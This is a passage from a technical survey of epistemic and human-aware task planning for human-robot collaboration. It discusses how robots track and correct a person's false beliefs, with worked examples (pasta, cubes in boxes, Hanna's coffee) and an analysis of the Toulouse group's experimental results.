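Favier and colleagues kept a delayed branch in their experiments only if it did not make the person wait. This is a sensible default for a helpful robot, but with a fixed rule the robot doesn't weigh the annoyance of a remark against the length of a pause. A busy cook might prefer a two-second wait to an interruption, while someone who enjoys conversation might not mind hearing about the salt.

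### The pasta example, turn by turn

The person moves first and can either add salt or go to the next room. If they leave, the robot can salt the water and tell them later, or wait. The planner explores all three branches, but the finished policy keeps only one of the robot's two alternatives.

In the tables below, each cell gives the true value followed by the person's estimated belief, with false beliefs in bold. If the person salts the water first, the plan goes like this:

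| Action | Stove on | Salt in water | Counter clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| Person adds salt | no / no | yes / yes | no / no |
| Robot turns on stove | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / no |
| Person goes to next room | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / no |
| Robot cleans counter | yes / yes | yes / yes | **yes / no** |
| Person grabs pasta and returns | yes / yes | yes / yes | **yes / no** |
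| Person pours pasta | yes / yes | yes / yes | **yes / no** |

The person knows about the salt because they added it, and about the stove because they were in the kitchen when the robot turned it on. They never learn that the counter is clean, because the model classifies this fact as inferable. The robot doesn't tell them, because the state of the counter does not affect what the person does next.

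If the person leaves first and the robot carries on with the cooking, the beliefs change as follows:

| Action | Stove on | Salt in water | Counter clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person goes to next room | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| Robot turns on stove | **yes / no** | no / no | no / no |
| Person grabs pasta | **yes / no** | no / no | no / no |
| Robot adds salt | **yes / no** | **yes / no** | no / no |
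| Person returns to kitchen | yes / yes | **yes / no** | no / no |
| Robot cleans counter | yes / yes | **yes / no** | yes / yes |
| Robot says that it has added salt | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| Person pours pasta | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |

While the person is in the next room holding a bag of pasta, they have false beliefs about the stove and the salt. Neither is relevant yet, because they will go back to the kitchen either way. When they arrive, the observation rule corrects their belief about the stove. Their belief about the salt becomes relevant only when they are about to choose between salting the water and pouring the pasta, and the planner inserts the message before that choice.

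If the robot waits instead, the plan needs no message:

| Action | Stove on | Salt in water | Counter clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person goes to next room | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| Robot turns on stove | **yes / no** | no / no | no / no |
| Person grabs pasta | **yes / no** | no / no | no / no |
| Robot delays | **yes / no** | no / no | no / no |
| Person returns to kitchen | yes / yes | no / no | no / no |
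| Robot adds salt | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / no |
| Person pours pasta | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / no |
| Robot cleans counter | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |

The robot still turns on the stove while the person is away, since they will see that it is on when they come back. It postpones only adding the salt. The robot is then idle for one turn, because the procedure inserts DELAY without looking for other work, such as cleaning the counter. The counter also stays dirty until after the person has poured the pasta, whereas in the other two branches the robot has cleaned it by then.

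### What soundness and completeness guarantee

Favier and colleagues give a short proof sketch for each theorem. To show soundness, meaning that every branch of the policy is executable, they examine the preconditions of each action in a branch. The agent performing the action must know that its preconditions hold, because it made them true itself, watched the other agent do so, saw the result, or was told by the other agent. For instance, the person always knows about the salt before pouring the pasta, whichever of the three branches they are in. Because the person may choose any branch and each one is executable, the whole policy is executable.

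Favier and colleagues prove that the planner is complete, meaning that it finds a solution whenever one exists. They start with a solution tree $\tau$ and remove all the messages and observations, leaving a simpler tree $\tau'$. They then consider an easier problem in which the agents are always together and every fact is inferable, so the person learns of each change as it happens. The tree $\tau'$ solves this problem, and an exhaustive search will generate it. The planner can then go through $\tau'$ one action at a time, updating the person's beliefs and adding messages where needed, which turns $\tau'$ back into a solution to the original problem.

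A designer can recreate the easier problem, which matches the original solver's assumptions, by labelling every fact as inferable and putting all the facts and both agents in one dummy place. The new planner can therefore represent everything the old one could. Favier and colleagues calculate that, for a fixed set of places, the extra labels enlarge the problem description at most in proportion to the number of facts.

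Both theorems assume that the person and robot take turns and that the shared task is a sequence of steps. Completeness also requires the exhaustive search, and it applies only to plans in which the robot corrects every relevant false belief. A plan that succeeds because the person stays mistaken doesn't count as a solution.

Completeness also depends on the robot being able to speak in time, which the proof sketch assumes without justification. Suppose the cook goes to the shop for missing ingredients and the robot then uses up the last of the oil. The cook needs to know this before leaving the shop, but the planner places messages when the two are together, and they were last together before the oil ran out. A phone call would solve the problem if the rule for placing messages allowed one.

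Both proofs assume that the person notices everything in the room and believes the robot as soon as it speaks. If a real cook wearing headphones misses the message about the salt, they may well salt the water again, and neither theorem rules this out.

### A robot that is never wrong and a person who is never unsure

The robot's beliefs are always correct, so it has to know even the results of actions it doesn't see the person take. Favier and colleagues therefore assume that a person's unobserved actions are deterministic. If the next room contained both spaghetti and penne, the policy tree would split according to which the person picked up. The robot in the kitchen couldn't see the choice, so it wouldn't know which branch to follow until the person came back.

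The modelled person, however, is never unsure. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that a cook returning to the kitchen might not know whether the robot has added salt, and might ask. If the robot has added it, this simplification does little harm, because the same message helps the cook whether they are mistaken or unsure. The simplification matters more when the robot has done nothing. The modelled cook then believes, correctly, that the water is unsalted, so the planner finds no false belief and the robot has no reason to speak. A real cook might still be unsure and have to taste the water. Engesser and colleagues' logic can identify the modelled cook's belief as a lucky one. *Beyond Static Assumptions* (2024) represents such cases in another way, by allowing a statement about beliefs to be true, false or unknown, while Shekhar and colleagues let the modelled person consider several possible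 worlds.

The observation rule also doesn't let the modelled person notice that something is missing. Suppose they are in the kitchen and wrongly believe that the pasta is there too, when it is in the next room. The rule updates only facts located where the person is, and the fact about the pasta's location belongs to the next room, so the person goes on believing that the pasta is in the kitchen even though they can't see it there. If they instead believe that the pasta is in the next room when it is in the kitchen, the rule corrects the mistake at once.

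The reason is that the planner has no separate fact meaning "the pasta is not in the kitchen". Favier and colleagues note that this doesn't affect completeness, because the planner treats the mistake as relevant and has the robot correct it. But the robot may tell someone that the pasta isn't in the kitchen when they have already noticed. Engesser and colleagues argue that planning with observations and false beliefs requires belief revision, meaning rules for giving up an old belief when new evidence contradicts it. Their formalism includes belief revision, and its computational complexity is no higher than that of classical planning.

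A project summary from the University of Toulouse also lists the difficulty of refuting false beliefs among the planner's limitations. It adds that a mobile robot's movements can affect whether someone can judge an object's orientation, which a fixed "observable" label doesn't capture. The group's follow-up, *A Knowledge Rich Task Planning Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration*, uses a more detailed model of what people can observe and incorporates existing software for reasoning about knowledge.

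### Correcting beliefs before or during the task

A robot can also wait to deal with a false belief until it appears during the task. Devin (2017) describes such a robot in *Decisional issues during Human-Robot Joint Action*, building on her earlier work with Alami. The robot follows a shared plan made by HATP and continually estimates what its partner knows about the plan and the surroundings. When the partner has to act, the robot checks whether they know that they should act and that they can. If they don't, it looks for a completed action they missed, and then for a precondition they don't know about. It also checks whether the partner is about to do something the plan doesn't call for.

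In Devin's main example, a robot and a person have to remove the books from a table, let the robot sweep it, and put the books back. The person moves one book and leaves. After waiting a while, the robot makes a new plan, moves the remaining book itself and sweeps the table. When the person returns, they can see that the books have moved but not that the robot has swept, so the robot tells them it has.

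Devin simulated this task and another in which the two agents scan coloured objects and sort them into boxes. The simulated person left and came back at random times, and Devin counted how many facts the robot told them, averaged over 100 runs:

| What the robot reports | Clearing the table | Scanning and sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the person needs to know | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| Every action the person missed | 2.14 | 2.61 |
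| Every action the robot performs | 3.72 | 10.0 |

The selective robot said much less in both tasks. But the simulated person did whatever the plan assigned them whenever they were present, so the counts don't show whether a real person would have coped with so little information.

Planning ahead also lets the robot choose to wait. Devin's robot detects that its partner doesn't know about the salt only after the salt is in the water. But a planner can only foresee absences that are in the person's task network, and Favier and colleagues accept that the robot must still react during the task to unpredictable ones, such as a phone call.

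Devin's robot also allows for some error in its estimate of its partner. If someone who seems to know what to do does nothing, the robot first treats its estimate as possibly mistaken and asks them to act. If they still do nothing, it looks for a plan without that action. The 2023 planner has no such check because it assumes its estimate of the person is correct. The two methods could be combined, using a policy for the absences the robot can predict and monitoring for the rest. Comparisons with the original HATP/EHDA solver can't measure how much anticipation adds to a robot that already reacts well.

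More recent reactive systems use other methods to decide which false beliefs matter. The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) lists the objects whose locations a person seems to have wrong, then uses a language model to pick out those relevant to the person's activity. This avoids a hand-written task network but depends on the language model choosing correctly. In *MindHelper* (2026), the robot speaks or acts only when a false belief stops someone from making progress, as when a man can't find an apple because he doesn't know it is now in the refrigerator. By that standard, it would not warn a cook who doesn't know the water is already salted, because that false belief wouldn't stop the cook from adding salt again.

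## Formal theory: planning when the person is unsure what the robot did

The 2023 planner models a person who is never unsure. It therefore can't represent a cook who spends five minutes in the next room and doesn't know whether the robot salted the water or was busy with the counter in the meantime.

According to the University of Toulouse project summary, the group began modelling this uncertainty partly because too much communication can frustrate people. If the cook is likely to ask about the salt, the robot can wait for the question.

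### Possible worlds

A possible world is a complete description of how things might be. If the cook doesn't know whether the water is salted, the planner keeps two worlds that differ only in the salt and records that the cook can't tell which one is real. A person knows a fact if it is true in every world they can't rule out. The cook knows that the stove is on if it is on in both worlds.

Dynamic epistemic logic turns this idea into a formal language. Engesser, Bolander and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination*, define an epistemic model as

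$$\mathcal{M}=\langle W,(\sim_i)_{i\in\mathcal{A}},V\rangle,$$

where $W$ is a set of worlds, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of agents and $V$ records which facts are true in each world. The relation $w\sim_i v$ means that agent $i$ can't distinguish $w$ from $v$. Knowledge is then

$$(\mathcal{M},w)\models K_i\varphi\quad\text{iff}\quad(\mathcal{M},v)\models\varphi\ \text{ for every } v\sim_i w.$$

In words, agent $i$ knows $\varphi$ in world $w$ if $\varphi$ is true in every world that $i$ can't distinguish from $w$.

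In their example, Anne is lending Bob her flat and has left the key under the doormat. There are two possible worlds, one with the key under the mat ($m$) and one without. Anne can tell them apart, but Bob can't. In the actual world, Anne knows the key is there ($K_{Anne}\,m$), Bob doesn't ($\neg K_{Bob}\,m$), and Anne knows that Bob doesn't ($K_{Anne}\neg K_{Bob}\,m$).

The last formula is hard to express if the planner keeps one list of beliefs per agent, as HATP/EHDA does. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann, 2021) therefore uses possible worlds instead.

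### What an action does to the worlds

An action in this logic consists of one or more events, each of which might be happening as far as some agent can tell. Each event $e$ has a precondition $\mathrm{pre}(e)$ and a postcondition that lists the facts it changes. Agents may be unable to distinguish two events, just as they may be unable to distinguish two worlds.

The product update computes the result of an action by pairing each world with each event that could happen in it:

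$$W'=\{(w,e)\mid(\mathcal{M},w)\models\mathrm{pre}(e)\}$$

$$(w,e)\sim'_i(v,f)\quad\text{iff}\quad w\sim_i v\ \text{ and }\ e\sim_i f$$

The second line means that an agent confuses two outcomes only if they could distinguish neither the worlds beforehand nor the events themselves.

Suppose the water is unsalted when the cook leaves, and the robot then either adds salt or does nothing. The one initial world and the two possible events produce two possible worlds. The cook is in the next room and can't distinguish the events, so they can't distinguish the resulting worlds. If the cook had stayed in the kitchen, they would have seen which event took place.

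If the robot has a second turn, in the unsalted world it can add salt or do nothing, but in the salted world it can only do nothing. This gives three worlds, two of which have salted water and differ only in when the robot added the salt.

Bolander and colleagues merge such duplicates. Their algorithm first groups worlds by the facts true in them and by which agents' relations lead out of them. It then repeatedly splits any group whose members lead to different groups, until no more splits are needed. In one of their test problems, two agents take turns flipping a coin, and only the one who flips it sees the result. The number of worlds stays at two if the planner merges duplicates, but otherwise doubles with each flip.

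### Plans that each agent can follow from their own side

Suppose Anne's goal is for Bob to have the key, and her plan is that Bob looks under the mat. The plan would work, since the key is there. But Bob doesn't know this, so Anne can't count on him to look. If she phones to tell him where the key is, he can work out for himself that he should look there.

Engesser and colleagues build this reasoning into their definition of a plan. Let $((a))\varphi$ mean that action $a$ is possible and leads to a state where $\varphi$ is true. Suppose agent $i$ does $a$ and agent $j$ then does $b$. From the initial state $s_0$, this is an implicitly coordinated plan for the goal $\gamma$ if

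$$s_0\models K_i((a))\,K_j((b))\,\gamma.$$

A longer plan has one more $K$ for each further action. The agent who goes first has to know that their action is possible and that, after it, the next agent will know the same about theirs, and so on up to the goal. With $h$ for "Bob has the key", Anne's improved plan satisfies

$$s_0\models K_{Anne}((\text{announce}))\,K_{Bob}((\text{try-take}))\,h.$$

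The planner checks each step with a perspective shift: it starts from the current state and considers every world that the next agent can't distinguish from the real one. Without the phone call, Bob's perspective includes the world where there is nothing under the mat, so the plan fails the check.

Favier and colleagues also call their policies "implicitly coordinated", but in their version the person only has to know that their next action is possible, not that the rest of the plan will succeed. Requiring the person to know both gives the robot a better reason to expect help, provided that real people reason about each other this deeply.

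Epistemic planning also lets agents volunteer information. In an example from Bolander's *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), a father phones an employee to say he wants to get hold of a birthday present. An employee who adopts his goal and knows which post office has the present can plan to tell him without being asked.

Because the agents don't agree on a plan in advance, they may choose incompatible plans. Engesser and colleagues' definition rules out actions that lead to a dead end, but the agents can still end up in a livelock, acting and replanning without ever finishing. For example, a cook might keep moving the pot to the left-hand burner while the robot keeps moving it back to the right.

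### Implicit coordination on a real robot

Bolander and colleagues put their planner on Pepper, a humanoid robot. Their motivating example is a person who asks a robot to help find their glasses. If the robot plans to find the glasses and announce where they are, it might tell the person, "I found your glasses! They are in your hands!" To avoid this, the planner's goal is that the person knows where the glasses are. This also has to be common knowledge, meaning that both agents know it, both know that they both know it, and so on. Otherwise one of them might keep searching after the other has finished.

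The planner searches an AND/OR graph, but it treats the person differently than HATP/EHDA does. Its OR nodes contain both agents' actions, and its AND nodes contain uncertain outcomes, such as what the robot will find in a box. The policy therefore needs only one good action by either agent at each point, rather than a response to everything the person might do. If the person does something unexpected, the robot replans, whereas HATP/EHDA would already have a branch for that choice if it was in the task network.

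Two cameras let the robot track faces, body poses and marked objects. After each action it detects, it computes the product update and removes the outcomes that contradict what the cameras recorded. It then acts if the policy gives it an action, waits if it expects the person to act under the policy, and replans otherwise. Only one agent may move at a time, so the robot uses coloured lights to show the person when it is their turn.

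In one demonstration, the robot and a person were each looking for a particular cube, and each could reach two of the four closed boxes. The robot's policy was to look in both of its boxes and speak only if it found the person's cube. In another, the two had to cross a grid without blocking each other, although each knew only their own destination. These demonstrations show that the system can run on a robot, but Bolander and colleagues did not measure whether it helped people.

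The planner's main limitation is that it represents knowledge and not belief. It assumes that the real world is always among the worlds a person considers possible, so it can model a person who is unsure but not one who is mistaken. Dynamic epistemic logic can represent false beliefs, and Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, had already used it on a robot for false-belief tasks like the Sally-Anne test.

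### What the person thinks the robot is doing

The epistemic planner by Shekhar and colleagues combines possible worlds with the task networks of HATP/EHDA. It adds a third model to the usual two:

- $\mathcal{M}_R$ is the robot's own model, which guides its actions.
- $\mathcal{M}_H$ is the robot's model of the person.
- $\mathcal{M}_H^R$ is the person's model of the robot, as the robot estimates it.

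Each world contains beliefs and an agenda for all three:

$$w=\big\langle(\mathrm{Bel}(R),tn_r),\ (\mathrm{Bel}(H),tn_h),\ (\mathrm{Bel}(R_H),tn_{r_h})\big\rangle$$

The third model allows the planner to predict what a person will think the robot has been doing while they were away. On each of the robot's turns, the planner takes these steps:

1. It picks the robot's real next action in the real world.
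2. In every world, it lists the actions that the person would expect of the robot there.
3. It treats the real and expected actions as the events of one action and applies the product update.
4. If the two agents are together, it lets the person distinguish the real event from the others. If they are apart, the person considers all of them possible.

When the agents meet again, the planner removes every world that the person can rule out by looking around. Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024) note in an earlier workshop paper, *Human-Aware Epistemic Task Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, that a world the robot knows to be impossible can remain after this step if the person cannot distinguish it from the real one.

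The modelled person acts only if their next action is possible in every remaining world. If that action depends on a fact that differs between worlds, the planner considers having the person ask about the fact or having the robot tell them. If the person is wrong about something in the same way in every world, the planner treats this as a false belief and corrects it as the 2023 planner would.

This makes the modelled person very cautious, since they never guess. A cook in a hurry might add some salt anyway, but the planner has no branch for that. Shekhar and colleagues also assume that the person knows what the robot can do and what is on its agenda, and can be wrong only about the robot's beliefs.

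### The cubes and the opaque boxes

Their main example has a red cube on the main table, a white cube on another table, and two opaque boxes on the main table. Cubes from different tables have to go into different boxes, but it doesn't matter which box is which. The person walks over to fetch the white cube while the robot deals with the red one. The real location is in bold:

| What happens | Where the red cube could be, for the person | Worlds |
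|---|---|---|
| Both agents are at the main table | **main table** | 1 |
| Person goes to the other table; robot picks up the red cube | main table, **robot's hand** | 2 |
| Person picks up the white cube; robot puts the red cube in box 1 | main table, robot's hand, **box 1**, box 2 | 4 |
| Person returns and looks around | **box 1**, box 2 | 2 |
| Robot says that box 2 is empty | **box 1** | 1 |

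When the person returns, they see that the red cube is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand, which leaves two possible worlds. Box 2 must be empty for them to put the white cube in it, and it is empty in only one of those worlds, so they may ask about the box. If they just stand there, the robot infers that they need to know and tells them. The person then puts the white cube in box 2.

With transparent boxes, the person could see the red cube as soon as they returned, and nobody would need to speak. With opaque boxes, the 2023 planner would assume that the person might put the white cube in box 1 because of an outdated belief, so the robot would speak as soon as they returned.

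The robot can also inform the person through its actions. Suppose the main table also had a yellow cube, which the robot is still holding when the person returns. If the robot puts it in box 1 while the person is watching, the person can work out that the red cube is there too, because cubes from the same table go in the same box. In the world where the red cube is in box 2, the robot's task network doesn't allow this action, so the product update removes that world. To do this, the robot has to hold the yellow cube until the person returns, even though it could have put it away earlier.

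This relies on the person making the inference. If they have forgotten the rule about tables or think the robot has made a mistake, they will still be unsure.

### How quickly the possibilities multiply

The planner has more to keep track of the longer the person is away. Let $m$ be the number of things the robot might do at each step, including nothing, and let $K$ be the maximum number of steps it can take during the absence. There are $m$ possibilities after one step. Each of these leads to $m$ more, so there are $m^2$ after two steps and $m^K$ after $K$ steps. If the person can continue the task in $b$ different ways when the two are together, the planner may have to explore

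$$O(b\times m^K)$$

states between the agents' separation and their reunion.

With $b=2$ and $m=3$, the bound is 18 for $K=2$ and 162 for $K=4$. Doubling the person's options would only double the total, so the length of the absence matters far more. The bound covers only one absence, and a second would multiply the possibilities again.

The real number is often smaller because some sequences of actions are impossible (the robot can't put a cube in a box before picking it up, for instance) and different sequences may end in the same situation. Even so, when Shekhar and colleagues increased $K$ from two to four, planning time for a task with three cubes and transparent boxes rose from about ten minutes to nearly three hours.

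The planner needs a fixed $K$, so the robot may have to stop working after $K$ actions, even if the person has stayed in the corridor to chat. Shekhar and colleagues intend the planner for short, face-to-face tasks, where this is less of a problem.

### What the designer has to write

In dynamic epistemic logic, a designer who writes each action's events by hand needs one version of "add salt" for when the cook is watching and another for when the cook is away. With three people who may each be watching or not, the designer needs $2^3=8$ versions.

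Templates can save some of this work. Bolander and colleagues use three in their glasses example, for looking to see whether something is true, announcing a fact, and changing something physically. Their template for physical changes works only when everyone sees the change, so it doesn't cover a robot that salts the water while the cook is away.

Shekhar and colleagues still rely on places and visibility, as the 2023 planner did, so the designer describes "add salt" only once. The Toulouse group has also connected its planner to GRAAL, an external reasoning program that updates the person's beliefs from the robot's observable actions.

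Explicit events can capture distinctions that simpler rules miss. When a robot looks into a box in front of someone, that person learns that the robot knows what is inside but does not learn what it is. Bolander and colleagues' template for looking represents both facts. The 2023 planner's rules do not represent what the person thinks the robot knows.

| Planner | What the designer supplies | What the modelled person can be |
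|---|---|---|
| Favier and colleagues, 2023 | Two task networks, places, types of fact | Wrong but never unsure |
| Bolander and colleagues, 2021 | Actions, events and who can distinguish them | Unsure but never wrong |
| Shekhar and colleagues, 2024 | Task networks, the person's model of the robot, places, visibility rules | Unsure or wrong |

The more expressive logic also makes planning harder. Bolander and colleagues allow knowledge to be nested to any depth, such as what the robot knows about what the person knows about the robot. The number of possible states can therefore be infinite, and the search may never end if the problem has no solution. Shekhar and colleagues limit the nesting to two levels.

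### When the person is wrong about the robot itself

A person may know exactly what the robot has done and still misunderstand it. *A unifying framework for expectation-aware AI planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) describes a warehouse robot that takes a long route because it can't use the short one. Its supervisor doesn't know this, so the detour baffles them, and they may already have made arrangements that depend on the short route.

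Model reconciliation deals with such cases by correcting the person's model of the robot. The planner compares the robot's real model with the one it thinks the person has, and looks for the smallest set of corrections $E$ that makes the robot's plan $\pi$ the best one in the person's eyes:

$$\min_E |E|\quad\text{such that}\quad\pi\ \text{is optimal in}\ \mathcal{M}_H^R+E$$

Suppose the supervisor doesn't know that the robot is too wide for the short aisle, that it has a new battery, or that it can carry 40 kilograms. Only the width explains the detour, so the robot only has to mention that. Favier and colleagues also search for the shortest message, but theirs corrects beliefs about the state of the task to change the person's next action. Model reconciliation can correct beliefs about the robot's abilities, and its purpose is to make the robot's plan understandable.

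The search can take a lot of computation, because $n$ differences between the models give $2^n$ possible sets of corrections, and testing each set requires finding the best plan in a different model. Sreedharan and colleagues avoid this by turning the problem into an ordinary planning problem. Each action has two sets of effects, one in the robot's model and one in the observer's, and additional "explanatory actions" change the observer's model. The robot can then explain itself in words or let the observer learn from what it does.

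They prove that this is theoretically no harder than the original planning problem. But the person in their example is a supervisor who needs to understand the plan, whereas HATP/EHDA also has to prepare for a partner's choices. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that their planner could use model reconciliation to drop the assumption that the person understands the robot's abilities and agenda.

### False expectations

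Recent work has turned from what people believe now to what they expect to happen. In June 2026, Gabriele Sartor and Rachid Alami presented *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner Integrating Agents Expectations* at HAXP, an ICAPS workshop on human-aware and explainable planning.

A 2026 manuscript by Bolander and Grosinger, *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models*, gives a formal account of false expectations. In their main example, Hanna is about to sweeten her coffee from a sugar dispenser that her robot knows contains salt. She falsely believes that the dispenser contains sugar and falsely expects the coffee to taste sweet. She also thinks that the blue car behind her house is red, but the robot has no reason to correct this.

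Their logic ranks worlds by how plausible each agent finds them, so Hanna can believe the dispenser contains sugar while the world with salt stays in the model. It also separates what she can distinguish before an action from what she can distinguish afterwards:

$$(\mathcal{M},w)\models B_i\varphi\quad\text{iff}\quad\varphi\text{ is true in the most plausible worlds of }[w]_{\sim_i}$$

$$(\mathcal{M},w)\models E_i\varphi\quad\text{iff}\quad\varphi\text{ is true in the most plausible worlds of }[w]_{\lessgtr_i}$$

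Here $[w]_{\sim_i}$ is the set of worlds that agent $i$ cannot distinguish from $w$ after the action, and $[w]_{\lessgtr_i}$ is the set that the agent cannot distinguish from $w$ before the action. Once Hanna has tasted the salt, she no longer believes that the dispenser contains sugar, but it is still true that she expected sugar.

The robot speaks only to prevent an undesirable outcome $U$, such as Hanna's disgust. An announcement $\varphi$ is relevant to a sequence of actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ if

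$$s\models\neg U\ \wedge\ [a_1;\dots;a_n](U\wedge E_i\neg U)\ \wedge\ [\Uparrow(i,\varphi);a_1;\dots;a_n](U\rightarrow E_iU),$$

where $[a]\psi$ means that $\psi$ is true after $a$, and $\Uparrow(i,\varphi)$ means telling agent $i$ that $\varphi$. The first part requires that nothing is wrong yet. The second requires that the actions will lead to $U$ although the person expects otherwise, and the third that the announcement would correct this expectation. The person can then change their plans. Bolander and Grosinger's rule avoids some of the unnecessary messages of the 2023 planner, such as telling a cook about a spoon they don't need.

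The timing of an announcement matters too. The robot can save the coffee by mentioning the salt before Hanna pours, but if it speaks after she pours and before she drinks, it only spares her the taste. In a longer example, Hanna may go hiking or stay at home, and her raincoat has fallen out through a hole in her backpack. At first, the robot doesn't know which she will do, and a warning about the hole would be useful only if she goes hiking. Once she picks up the backpack, the robot knows that she is going, and she can still easily mend the hole and repack the raincoat. If the robot waits until she is on the mountain, she has to travel home to fetch the raincoat.

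Bolander and Grosinger prove that, for outcomes that don't involve anyone's knowledge, the robot can find a relevant announcement, or establish that there is none, in time polynomial in the size of the model after all the actions. But that model can be much larger than the original problem description, and finding the shortest announcement may take much longer.

The definition doesn't cover every false expectation. If Hanna correctly believes that her tablet is charged but doesn't realise that the battery will run out while she reads, she has no false belief about the present for the robot to correct. The robot would have to warn her that the battery will run out, and Bolander and Grosinger leave this kind of warning for future work.

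They have not yet implemented the method on a robot, and they assume that the robot already knows which actions the person will take. A planner like HATP/EHDA could supply the possible sequences of actions from its policy tree, but the robot would still have to decide whether to give a warning that is useful in some branches and a nuisance in others.

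## Computer experiments on generated problems

The Toulouse group tested its belief-tracking planners on computer-generated problems in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first two experiments measured how often a planner found a workable plan and how often the plan made the robot speak. The third measured how long planning took. The "person" in each problem was the planner's own model of a person, so no real people took part.

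### Three tasks and 1,536 starting points

In 2022, Favier and colleagues used two tasks. One was cooking pasta, in a version where only the robot can add salt and the person can't pour the pasta until the water is salted and the stove is on. In the other, a robot and a person prepare three boxes, each of which needs a sticker and a fixed number of balls before it can be sent. Either can add balls, but only the robot can apply stickers and only the person can send boxes. When one ball is left in the bucket, the person goes to another room for more. On returning, they can see whether a box has a sticker, but the model treats the number of balls in it as inferable, so they don't know how many the robot has added.

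In 2023, Favier and colleagues kept both tasks but let either agent add the salt. They also added a third task, car maintenance. The robot tops up the washer fluid and the engine oil at the front of the car, then puts the oil can away in a cabinet. The person checks the two headlights, replaces a bulb at the rear, and closes the bonnet at the end. The washer fluid level is observable. The oil level is inferable, and so is whether the can is back in the cabinet.

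Within each task, the problems differ only in how they start. Five facts can each be true or false, the person can be right or wrong about three of them, and either agent can make the first move:

$$2^5\times 2^3\times 2=512$$

The person is right about all three facts in only one of the eight combinations of right and wrong beliefs. So 64 of each task's 512 problems (12.5%) start with matching beliefs, and the other 448 (87.5%) start with at least one false belief. The 2022 experiment had the same split. The three tasks give 1,536 problems in total, but these vary only modestly because the actions and the goal never change within a task.

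### Where the original solver failed

The baseline in both years was the original HATP/EHDA solver, which assumes that both agents notice every action. In 2022 it succeeded on 18.6% of the cooking problems and 25.0% of the box problems, an average of 21.8%, while the new solver succeeded on all of them.

The original solver failed in two ways. In 77.0% of its cooking failures and 83.3% of its box failures, the plan contained an inapplicable action, one that was impossible given the true state or what the other agent believed. The person who walks to the next room for pasta that is already in the kitchen is an example. The remaining failures were deadlocks. Suppose the water is salted from the start but the person doesn't know this. They fetch the pasta and wait for the robot to add salt, while the robot has nothing left to do:

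```
person: WAIT  ->  robot: IDLE  ->  person: WAIT  ->  robot: IDLE
```

The 2023 paper separates the problems that start with a false belief from the rest. The original solver's success rates were:

| Task | Problems starting with a false belief | All problems |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 6.9% | 18.6% |
| Boxes | 14.3% | 25.0% |
| Car | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| Average | 7.1% | 18.7% |

The two columns are linked, because the solver always succeeds when the beliefs match at the start. For cooking, the overall rate is

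$$0.125\times 1+0.875\times 0.069\approx 0.185.$$

The table shows 18.6% because of rounding. The solver must have found plans for 31 of the 448 harder problems, which is slightly more than 6.9%, and adding the 64 easy ones gives 95 out of 512. In the car task, it solved only the 64 easy problems.

The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of problems. If half of them had started with matching beliefs, the same solver would have scored about 54% instead of 18.7%. The 7.1% figure is more informative because it covers only the problems that the new solver was meant to handle. The scores for cooking and boxes are identical in the two papers, so only the car task provided new information about the baseline in 2023.

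Even on the easy problems, the original solver is held to a looser standard of success, which favours it in the comparison. In the pasta example, it accepts a plan in which the person returns and pours the pasta without anyone mentioning the salt, although under the new solver's rules the person would be about to salt the water again.

In another respect, the comparison puts the baseline at a disadvantage, because it ran without the hand-made patches that a designer can add for false beliefs. The experiments show that the new solver doesn't need such patches in three tasks, but not that the baseline could not have handled those tasks if a patient designer had added them.

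### How often the robot speaks

Since the new solver always succeeds, the more interesting result is how often it needs speech to do so. The figures are the percentages of plans that contain at least one message:

| Task | 2022 | 2023, speech only | 2023, speech or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 54.9% | 69.5% | 65.2% |
| Boxes | 68.8% | 79.7% | 75.0% |
| Car | not tested | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| Average | 61.9% | 72.6% | 68.1% |

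Favier and colleagues compare these rates with the 87.5% of problems that start with a false belief and conclude that the robot speaks only when it has to. In 2022 they went further and credited situation assessment with handling "a major part of the divergences". That claim is open to doubt, because 38.1% of that year's plans had no message and some of these may have come from the 12.5% of problems that started with matching beliefs. Between 29% and 44% of the problems that started with a false belief therefore needed no message. Situation assessment may also have corrected some false beliefs in plans where the robot still had to mention others, but the papers count plans rather than facts.

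Letting the robot delay an action lowered the average from 72.6% to 68.1%, which removes speech from about one in sixteen of the plans that had it. This gain is small given how well the feature works in the pasta example, probably in large part because of the choice of problems. A delay can prevent a false belief from arising, but it can't correct one that the person has at the start, and seven-eighths of the problems start with one. The rule against making the person wait may also have excluded some delays. Problems with matching beliefs at the start and a long absence in the middle would be a better test of how much delaying helps.

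The measure is coarse, because a plan with one short remark counts the same as a plan with five. The plan is also a tree, so it may contain a message on a branch the person never takes. Devin's earlier simulations counted the facts the robot told its partner in each run, which is closer to what a listener would experience.

A rate of 68% is also hard to judge without knowing how much a more talkative robot would say. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which studies a robot that asks its partner questions, makes a more useful comparison. It tests its planner against one version that never asks and another that asks about every uncertainty. The equivalent for the pasta robot would be a version that reports everything the person missed. Under the Toulouse planner's assumptions, that version would also succeed every time, because it would leave no false belief uncorrected. The success rate therefore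 can't show that selective messages are better than constant ones. Showing that would require counting what each robot says, and the 2022 and 2023 experiments included no such comparison.

### Hours of planning for three cubes

The 2022 and 2023 papers don't give planning times, but Shekhar and colleagues report them for their 2024 epistemic planner, which also handles a person who is unsure what the robot did. They ran it on nine problems, six about sorting cubes into two boxes and three about cooking dinner. In the dinner task, the robot cuts, washes, cooks and seasons vegetables, while the person chooses when to fetch spices from the pantry. When the person returns, they can't see whether the robot has washed or seasoned the vegetables.

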